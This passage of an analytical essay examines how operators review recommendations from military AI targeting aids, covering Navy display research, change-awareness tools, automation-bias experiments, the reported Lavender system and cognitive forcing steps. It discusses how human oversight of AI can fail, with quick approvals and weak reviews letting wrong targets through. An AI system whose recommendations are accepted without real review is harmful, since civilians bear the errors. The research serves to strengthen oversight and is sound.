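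### The Navy's display for tracks

The US Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after the Vincennes, whose crew had to compare altitudes from memory, shot down Flight 655. Researchers first tested experienced officers on the existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of new information.

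The program then built a prototype for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe its six parts in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. One part, the track history, plotted an aircraft's past movement with the ranges of its weapons and the ship's, so officers could see a climb or a turn without remembering earlier numbers. Another, called "basis for assessment", explained why the computer classified the aircraft as threatening or harmless. It listed the evidence for and against that classification and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. Officers could also call up the raw data for any contact.

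A revised version added a map with all the tracks. It also had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending, close to what Admiral Crowe had asked for in 1988. Alerts showed their age instead of a clock time, because officers wanted to know the age and would otherwise have had to calculate it.

Morrison and colleagues tested the earlier version with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team handled two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with the prototype beside its usual displays and two with the usual displays alone. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, perhaps because the contacts had become obvious by then. They were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they asked for and passed on basic sensor data by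 voice less often. The paper shows the sizes of the first two effects only in bar charts.

The officers were watching the prototype in 66 percent of the observers' checks and rated its usefulness almost 6 out of 7 on average. They relied most on the parts they could read quickly. They used the basis for assessment less, but said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

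This is good evidence that a better display can help experienced crews, but it doesn't isolate the value of showing history. The researchers lacked the resources to test each part separately, so the benefit could have come mainly from a clearer layout or from the list of recommended actions. Teams defended better against real threats, but the results don't include how often they attacked friendly or neutral aircraft, the error that had prompted the program. The display's effect on these false alarms therefore remains uncertain.

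### Changes that operators miss

Without a record of changes, an operator has to notice each one as it happens. People often miss even large changes to a picture if they glance away or something interrupts them, which psychologists call change blindness. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) confirmed that it occurs when people manage critical events on a combat display.

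Changes are harder to notice when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people watched a military map for symbols that appeared or vanished. They noticed 80 percent of changes that happened alone. When three happened together, they noticed 69 percent of the changes but caught all three only 37 percent of the time. They were also worse at noticing disappearances than appearances. Operators may therefore be slow to notice when a detection drops below the display threshold and its box disappears.

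Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, tested an Army command display on which a symbol's type or affiliation could change. If a symbol changed just as people finished another task, they noticed it less than half the time. She suggested that the software list what had changed during an interruption so that the operator wouldn't have to work it out.

### Change tables and instant replay

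Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John designed a list of changes for naval air defense called Change History Explicit, or CHEX. The software detects significant changes, such as a drop in altitude or a turn towards the ship, and adds each one to a table beside the map. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and selecting an aircraft highlights its rows.

*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (2005) summarizes Smallman and St. John's first experiment, in which undergraduates looked for threatening changes among 13 or 40 aircraft. With only the current map, they correctly identified 34 percent of critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence fell by 26 percent after they tried the task. A plain table that wasn't linked to the map helped, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft didn't help further.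 On the 40-aircraft map, people with CHEX identified changes 80 percent faster than people with no aid and 40 percent faster than those with the plain table and circles.

St. John, Smallman and Manes then compared CHEX with instant replay in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005). They divided 35 people among five displays. Each person monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, with interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes.

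| Aid | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The map showed the current situation | About 60% of changes reported |
| Plain replay | The map replayed the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed | About 60% of changes reported |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles marked changed aircraft during the replay | Nearly 80% reported |
| Markers on the live map | Triangles stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
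| CHEX | A linked table described each change | 100% reported, with the fewest errors |

After an interruption, people took an average of 10 seconds to report a change with CHEX, 23 seconds with no aid and 32 seconds with plain replay. Replay slowed them down, and they still had to spot the changes themselves as the aircraft moved quickly across the screen. Even so, they used it about 30 times per scenario, so an operator's request for a replay button isn't good evidence that it would help.

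The differences are large enough to be convincing even with only about seven people per display. But the task favored CHEX, because people had to report exactly the changes its table listed, and the list was apparently complete and correct. A table of a classifier's label changes would contain many false entries. If a display had 200 tracks and each had a 1 percent chance of changing its label in any second, the table would grow by about 120 rows a minute. Designers could wait to list a change until the new class had led for several seconds, but then the table might never show a brief, correct sign that the supposed launcher was a crane.

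### Designs for learned classifiers

A display for learned classifiers could borrow from both Navy projects. The table applies five designs to the vehicle labeled "launcher" above.

| Design | What the operator would see | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of class probabilities | "Launcher" and "crane" changing places three times, with a blank for the cloud | TADMUS track history, not tested alone |
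| Separate rows for sensors | The satellite favoring "crane", the drone "launcher", the radar neither | The 2026 used-car experiment described below |
| Data age | "Satellite photograph: 86 minutes old" | TADMUS alert ages, not tested alone |
| Provenance | The old survey behind the database entry | TADMUS basis for assessment, not tested alone |
| Mark on human edits | "Analyst changed to 'crane', 09:05; overwritten 09:40" | TADMUS officers' requests to override assessments |

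The evidence for all five is thin. No published experiment seems to have given operators a timeline of a classifier's probabilities. The work on data age and provenance supports them mostly by analogy, since TADMUS displays showed aircraft movements and a computer's threat assessments, not the frame-by-frame scores of an image classifier.

A timeline would need to show the scores from individual frames as well as the combined probability. With double counting, the combined probability could climb to 99.6 percent over five frames while each frame's score stayed at 75 percent, making poor evidence look steadily better. The line should also break when observation stops, because a continuous line would suggest that somebody had kept the vehicle in view.

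Mishra and colleagues tested separate rows for sensors more directly, though not in a military setting. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Every participant saw an AI model's overall assessment of each car, and half also saw its separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The overall assessment was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two partial assessments agreed.

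People who saw the partial verdicts followed correct advice more often (75 percent instead of 70) but overruled wrong advice less often (36 percent instead of 42). Their overall accuracy rose by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Seeing the partial verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed.

The experiment put separate rows at a disadvantage because its designers made agreement between them uninformative. When sensors are independent, a label they agree on should be more likely to be right, and an operator would have reason to follow it. But if a drone image, an analyst's report and a database entry all come from one photograph, their agreement is as uninformative as in the experiment, yet three matching rows could be very persuasive. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict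 means for reliability. That would reduce false reassurance, though the operator would also need to know when only one sensor had detected the object.

The display could trace each row to its original observation and group rows that share one. If three reports relied on the same photograph, the operator would see "one photograph, three reports" instead of three separate sources. Maven's data tags might make this possible if they preserve the link between each report and the photograph it relied on.

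The display also needs to show separate ages for a vehicle's position and its label. A radar might have updated the position two seconds ago, while the label "launcher" came from a photograph taken three days ago. A single "last updated" time would make both look recent.

A mark on a human edit should show the time, the previous label and the evidence the person used. It should not make the new label look more certain, because a person also entered the mistaken "F-14" tag on the Vincennes. If the model later favors another class, the display could keep the analyst's label and flag the conflict instead of replacing the label without notice.

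### The cost in clutter and reading time

More history takes longer to read. In the earlier launcher example, spending five extra seconds on each box's history would add an hour and a half to the three hours of checking.

History tools can also slow people who don't seem to be using them much. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 62 students in a simulation of air defense on a Canadian frigate. The students classified aircraft, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them. Some had a simplified change table like CHEX, some had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the rest had neither. After a 24-second interruption, students with no tool took 2.1 seconds to resume work, compared with 2.6 seconds with the change table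 and 3.0 with the timeline.

Half a second matters little to an analyst, but the tools had other drawbacks. Students with the change table reported a higher mental load, and those with the timeline destroyed hostile aircraft later. Students with a tool looked at it for only 5 to 7 percent of the 40 seconds after an interruption, and they moved their eyes between parts of the screen less than students without one.

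This contradicts the CHEX results less than it seems to. Hodgetts and colleagues arranged for no aircraft to become hostile during or just after an interruption, so the change table had fewer important changes to show when the students came back. That kept the table's benefit small without removing its drawbacks. In real use, both would depend on how often something important changed while the operator was away.

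One way to reduce clutter is to show a change only if the operator seems to have missed it. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training, who protected a simulated convoy using three drones. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they didn't look at an important change within three seconds, a message, a color change or a flashing box drew attention to it. The students scored higher overall with these cues, but the improvement was clear only among those who had already done a session without them. The cues didn't significantly speed up the students' first decision after an interruption.

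Practice may explain part of the gain, especially because 88 percent of the participants said they hadn't noticed the cues. Eye tracking also can't show whether someone understood a change. If an operator was looking at a box when its label switched from "crane" to "launcher", the software would count the change as seen.

For most targeting displays, the best compromise is probably to keep the full history in a panel for the selected track and put a small mark on the map when something important has changed. With only a panel, operators have to know when to open it. The mark should name the change, for example "was crane" or "one sensor only". In the CHEX experiment, participants whose displays marked changes with plain red triangles found most of the changes but often had to guess what they were.

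## How operators accept or reject a recommendation

After looking at a detection, its score and perhaps its history, an operator has to accept it, reject it or leave it alone. The software determines how much effort each choice takes. Suppose a display offers "launcher 0.72" for nomination with the "Accept" button already highlighted. Pressing Enter sends the nomination up the chain of command, while rejecting it requires opening a form and typing a reason. An operator who is tired, unsure or behind schedule will probably press Enter.

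### What each choice costs

| Design choice | Favors accepting | Doesn't favor accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected answer | "Accept" | None |
| No response | The detection moves on after a set time | The detection waits or expires |
| Clicks | One to accept, three to reject | The same number for both |
| Batches | One click accepts a whole screen | Each detection needs its own click |
| Order | The model's label appears first | The operator labels the image first |
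| Reasons | Only rejections need one | Both need one, or neither does |

Some designs in the middle column have good reasons behind them. For example, engineers can retrain the model using the reasons operators type when they reject a recommendation. But if only rejections need a reason, operators who disagree with the model have to do extra work and leave a record that a superior might question.

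Seeing the model's label first changes the question the analyst has to answer. If the display already shows "launcher," the analyst only has to decide whether the object could be a launcher, and a crane under netting could pass for one. An analyst who has already typed "crane" will notice that the model's label is different.

Public accounts of Maven don't describe these settings. The experiments below varied the advice people got but not the buttons, so the table lists likely effects, which the experiments didn't measure.

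### Acting unless stopped

Air-defense systems provide the clearest public examples of what happens when an operator does nothing. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the modes of Patriot and Aegis, which offer nearly the same choices.

| What the software does | Patriot mode | Aegis mode | If the operator does nothing |
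|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Manual identification | Manual identification | The track has no identity |
| Assigns identities | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | The software's identity stands |
| Picks out threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | Nothing fires |
| Engages threats | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | The system fires |

Identification and firing are separate steps, so a person can approve every shot without identifying any of the targets. According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person approved firing on a track that the software had misidentified.

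The Army and the Navy used these similar modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, partly because crews have so little time to respond to a ballistic missile. On Aegis ships, several sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also gave them a default. If time was short and the right reply didn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

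In the Vincennes incident, the Mode III code in the Aegis computer didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, and the track was still marked "assumed enemy". Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognize it.

Whether a system should act unless stopped depends on how much harm waiting could do. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and its crew has time to review 70, of which 63 are right. The crew judges all 70 correctly. If the system waits for approval, it engages 63 real targets, misses 27 and makes no mistaken attacks. If it acts unless stopped, it engages all 90 real targets and 3 wrong ones. Against incoming missiles, 27 misses could be a disaster. Most unreviewed detections of launchers in satellite photographs can wait, although some of the launchers may drive away.

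### Seconds per decision

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. At that rate, a cell of 20 people has 72 person-seconds for each decision. If one officer has to approve them all, that officer has 3.6 seconds for each. The 72-second figure overstates the time available, because the same people also have to locate targets, rank them and match them to weapons.

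At that pace, the time it takes to reject a recommendation starts to limit how often an approver can do it. Suppose accepting takes one second and rejecting, with a typed reason, takes 15. An approver with an average of 3.6 seconds per recommendation could reject at most 19 percent of them, with no time left to look at any. If half the objects labeled as launchers were actually cranes, the approver would have to fall behind or accept most of the cranes as launchers.

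The pace in the 2026 Iran war was slower, at least for strikes. One person approving all 13,000 targets around the clock for 38 days would have had about four minutes for each. On the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, that person would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many people presumably shared the work, but they also had to consider targets they rejected.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares hypothetical analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. If a reviewer used to spend an eight-hour day on each target, the same total review time would now allow less than three minutes for each.

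In three minutes, an operator may easily confirm that a clear photograph shows a tank, but is much less likely to find out whether anyone lives in the building next to it.

### Following a machine that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight gray images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

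| Result | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 68 percent of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65 percent when a plain machine disagreed by text. People who had first answered "civilian" were less likely to change their answer than those who had first answered "enemy".

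Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants' behavior was more reasonable than that suggests, because nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Suppose someone who is right 72 percent of the time believes the robot is right 85 percent of the time. When they disagree, that person should expect the robot to be right about 69 percent of the time, so reversing their own choice makes sense. A robot that accurate would disagree with them in about four of the 12 rounds. The actual robot, which answered at random, disagreed in about six, and few people would notice the difference. The participants' mistake was assuming that an untested machine was good at the task. The researchers caution that the task wasn't meant to model how the military identifies targets.

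In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could then change their answer, usually after getting advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst.

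People changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. The advice was random, so about half of it should have contradicted their initial answers, and they probably switched in a little under half of those cases. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated rate of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rate includes switches to right answers, which are not mistakes. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer.

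### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

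The researchers think military training may explain this but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took part three years after the civilians and were also better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the aid had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. A reassuring description of a badly tested system could mislead the same cadets.

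Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that this is far more common than following wrong advice. The figure is probably misleading, because the advice was right in only about half the rounds, and participants would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations to reach it. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

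*Black Box Warfare* (2026) gave 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting aid and found "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on software, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, apparently describing the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, though more detailed information closed the gap.

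Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but comparing software with officers shows only which source people prefer. Participants could approve fewer strikes recommended by software than by officers and still approve too many from both. More detail closed the gap, but that is an improvement only if the extra strikes people approved were justified. A reader of Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), also wondered whether participants had acted differently because researchers were watching.

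Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that labeled objects on the screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The labels had almost no effect in either direction, and made no significant difference in straightforward scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. This is unsurprising if a label such as "vehicle" only names something the viewer can already see.

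These results conflict less than they appear to, because people followed the machine most when they couldn't judge for themselves. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, participants who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who deferred to the machine. An operator looking at a blurred image of a netted launcher is similarly unsure, and the model may also be least reliable on such images.

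### Lavender

The best-known account of operators approving a machine's targets in war is journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The army set a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets, about 37,000 of them at the peak.

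The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right about 90 percent of the time. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would reveal a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian listed because he had a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a database that combines sources could also feed a ranked list of people. But they conflict directly on how carefully analysts checked the targets.

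Anonymous testimony can't settle that. Readers don't know which units the six officers served in, how many approvals they saw, or whether the 20 seconds was typical or one person's experience during the busiest weeks. People who are unhappy with a practice may also be more willing to talk about it. But few outsiders could have observed the process, and the military doesn't seem to have published review times that contradict the officers.

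In a footnote to the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the choice of cut-off influenced the results more than individual reviewers did.

Based on the reported numbers, a lack of staff probably can't fully explain such short checks. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, which ten analysts working ten hours a day could finish in a month. A full working day on each person would take 296,000 hours, so the list was far too long for that. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list weren't militants.

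The Lavender case can be consistent with the Israeli experiment, because officers in a war have orders, quotas and commanders waiting, while participants in an experiment decide for themselves. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Staff who follow such procedures will approve bad recommendations even if they have no automation bias.

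### What a reviewer can catch

Officials often describe a human in the loop as the safeguard against a model's errors, and a competent reviewer can remove many of them. In the earlier example with a low display threshold, a detector drew 90 boxes on launchers and 999 on other objects. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the launcher boxes and 10 percent of the others approves 81 launchers and 100 other objects, which raises the share of correct boxes from 8 to 45 percent. If a second reviewer of equal skill then checked the approved boxes, 73 launchers and 10 other objects would remain, and 88 percent of the boxes would be correct.

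The second figure is correct only if the two reviewers make independent errors, which is unlikely if they look at the same photograph. If the second reviewer sees "accepted by analyst" and approves everything, the share stays at 45 percent. Checking against another image or an intercepted signal could help more than adding a second approval.

A similar calculation shows when advice improves a person's decisions. Let *p* be how often the person is right alone, *q* how often the aid is right, and *s* the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. If their errors are independent and the person gives way equally often to good and bad advice, then

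change in accuracy = *s* × (*q* − *p*)

A person who is right 72 percent of the time and defers to an aid in 60 percent of disagreements, much like Holbrook's laboratory participants, would be right about 83 percent of the time with an aid that is 90 percent accurate. With an aid that guesses at random, the person's accuracy would fall to about 59 percent. People who can tell good advice from bad do better than this calculation predicts, as the pilots with a changing confidence score may have done.

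A veto at the approval step can save lives, as it might have done for the Tornado's crew, but some critics think this step comes too late to matter. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues this about approving or vetoing a specific strike. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. The critics are right that a reviewer can't make up for a bad cut-off or for having only 3.6 seconds per decision.

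Operators can also reject only what the display shows them. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several options but gives the system's choice too much weight, from cases in which the other options never appear. Someone asked to approve a strike on a launcher boxed on the screen can reject it, but can't choose a better target that fell below the display threshold.

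The reviewer also needs authority to refuse a target whose label is correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, and Shereshevsky worries that faster target production will weaken that restraint. His argument is theoretical, but it applies to the display's rejection form. If "wrong label" is the only reason on the form, an officer who thinks a correctly identified truck isn't worth the risk to the houses around it can't record that.

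Reviewers need to be able to stop the queue or switch the model off when it is failing, as operators in the 18th Airborne Corps could. If half of the launchers it reports in a morning are actually cranes, rejecting them one at a time isn't enough.

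## Making operators think before they accept

Designers can also use the approval step to slow an operator down. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people think about a case before they can accept a recommendation. For a detection labeled "launcher 0.72", the software might hide the label until the analyst has typed their own, or disable the "Accept" button until the analyst has opened a second photograph.

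### From medicine to software

The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses happen because a doctor who knows enough to find the right explanation settles too early on a familiar one. Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" for emergency doctors in 2003, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They distinguish forcing functions, which interrupt a person at the moment of decision, from courses that teach people about bias in advance. Forcing functions in medicine include a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" and a rule that the doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative. All are meant to replace quick, habitual judgment with slower reasoning, which people tend to avoid because it takes effort.

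The medical evidence is mixed. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a systematic review, cites work in which deliberate reflection roughly doubled trainee doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomized trial with medical professionals in Britain, Ireland and North America. The tool didn't lower their error rate, although doctors who tried it in interviews liked it.

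### Six kinds of interruption

| Step | On a display with a possible launcher | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The analyst labels the object, then sees the model's label | The analyst needs time to form an opinion |
| Advice on request | The label stays hidden until the analyst clicks for it | Clicking can become automatic |
| Timed delay | "Accept" stays gray for 30 seconds | The analyst can simply wait |
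| Required reason | The analyst types what in the image supports "launcher" | One stock phrase fits every case |
| Partial explanation | The software points out a long tube and leaves the analyst to judge what it is | The software may point to the wrong feature |
| Second reviewer | Another analyst labels the image without seeing the first answer | It takes twice the labor |

Making a decision before seeing the advice guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Showing advice only when people ask for it is supposed to keep them from holding more firmly to their own view, as they can when unwanted advice contradicts it. Delaying the advice gives people time to form their own guess and then compare the two.

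If a targeting display hides the label but still shows the box, an analyst who has to name the object inside already knows that the model found something there. To get an independent answer, the software would also have to show some patches of ground without boxes, which adds work.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these steps on 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor, picking each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. In the rest, it failed to detect that ingredient and suggested removing one that did not need replacing.

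Each worker used two designs, drawn at random from nine, for 12 scored meals each. The paper reports results for six of the designs:

- no AI
- a suggestion with an explanation
- the same, plus a confidence figure when the AI was unsure
- a suggestion that appeared only on request
- a suggestion that appeared after the worker had answered, who could then change the answer
- a suggestion that appeared after a 30-second wait

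The table combines the two plain AI designs and the three forcing designs, as the main analysis did.

| Result | No AI | Plain AI designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (out of 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

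The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64 to 48 percent. But on the meals that the AI got wrong, people without any AI still did far better than people with a forcing step. Overall accuracy also hardly changed, so people must have done worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right. The averages imply that they removed the right ingredient on those meals about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent with the plain designs. The forcing designs may therefore have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. That could still be an improvement in targeting, where attacking a bus is usually much worse than missing a launcher.

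The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences were not statistically significant. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people give the lowest ratings to the designs that protect them most. The pattern is plausible, but the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another in effectiveness or ratings, so the experiment can't show which is best.

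They also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, gained more, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in choosing both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent among people high in the trait and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest. Accuracy in choosing just the ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent. An army could probably not count on its analysts being high in the trait, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that the others would gain nothing.

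### What later experiments found

Forcing steps may help less when the advice is text written by a language model. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people answer employees' questions from a reference document, with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. The forcing steps included reading the document first and drafting an answer before seeing the model's. These steps generally improved the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented text. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's wrong one to the end, even though the two conflicted. An analyst who did this in an intelligence summary could call the same vehicle a crane in one sentence and a launcher in the next.

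What the question is about seems to matter as well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they saw its draft. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another to say what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more demanding. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. In separate interviews, people thought the "what if" question was more helpful, another case in which users' preferences are a poor guide to what works. For the launcher, a question about assumptions might be "What would have to be true for this to be a crane?"

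Partial explanations are a gentler form of forcing. De Jong and colleagues (2025) studied displays that leave out part of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to fill it in. In a summary of this and related work, Ghosh and colleagues write that partial explanations have reduced overreliance, in some cases without lowering accuracy.

Forcing operators to think may be unnecessary if detections are easy enough to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. They argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because checking them was about as hard as doing the task alone. When an explanation was much easier to check, overreliance fell without any forcing step. Showing a second image of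 the vehicle beside the first might therefore reduce overreliance more than a 30-second timer would.

Asking operators to decide first also assumes that the model hasn't already shaped their judgment. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simulated tissue images with help from an AI that consistently made the same type of error. When they later worked without the AI, they kept making the same errors. An analyst who has spent months with a model that mistakes cranes for launchers may type "launcher" for a crane before the model's label appears, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

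### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested having people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice when time was short. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles, presented as choosing medicines for sick aliens. Some had countdown timers on the screen.

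| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice shown at once | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, advice shown at once | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, it made no significant difference when the advice appeared. With a timer, people who saw the advice immediately followed much more of the wrong advice, and answering first largely prevented this. Accuracy was about the same either way, so the main drawback of answering first was that it took longer. At these rates, people who saw the advice immediately would get about 22 answers right and 7 or 8 wrong in 20 minutes, while people who answered first would get about 17 right and 5 wrong. Which approach is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

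People who followed wrong advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, answering first raised their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent under time pressure, but mostly slowed the others down. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the step to the person and the puzzle.

### When a 30-second check pays

A check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes. Per recommendation, that condition is

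*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × (*f* + *d*) × *M* + *T*

where:

- *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong
- *c* is the share of those that the check catches
- *W* is the cost of acting on a wrong recommendation
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects because of the check
- *d* is the share of right recommendations for which the delay comes too late
- *M* is the cost of losing a real target
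- *T* is the cost of the operator's time

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the check catches 40 percent of errors and leads the operator to reject 2 percent of good recommendations. Suppose also that attacking the wrong object counts as a loss of 20 units, and 30 seconds of the operator's time counts as a loss of 0.01 units.

| Situation | Right recommendations lost to delay | Cost of losing a real target | The check pays if the error rate exceeds |
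|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | 0% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Launcher about to move | 10% | 1 | 1.6% |
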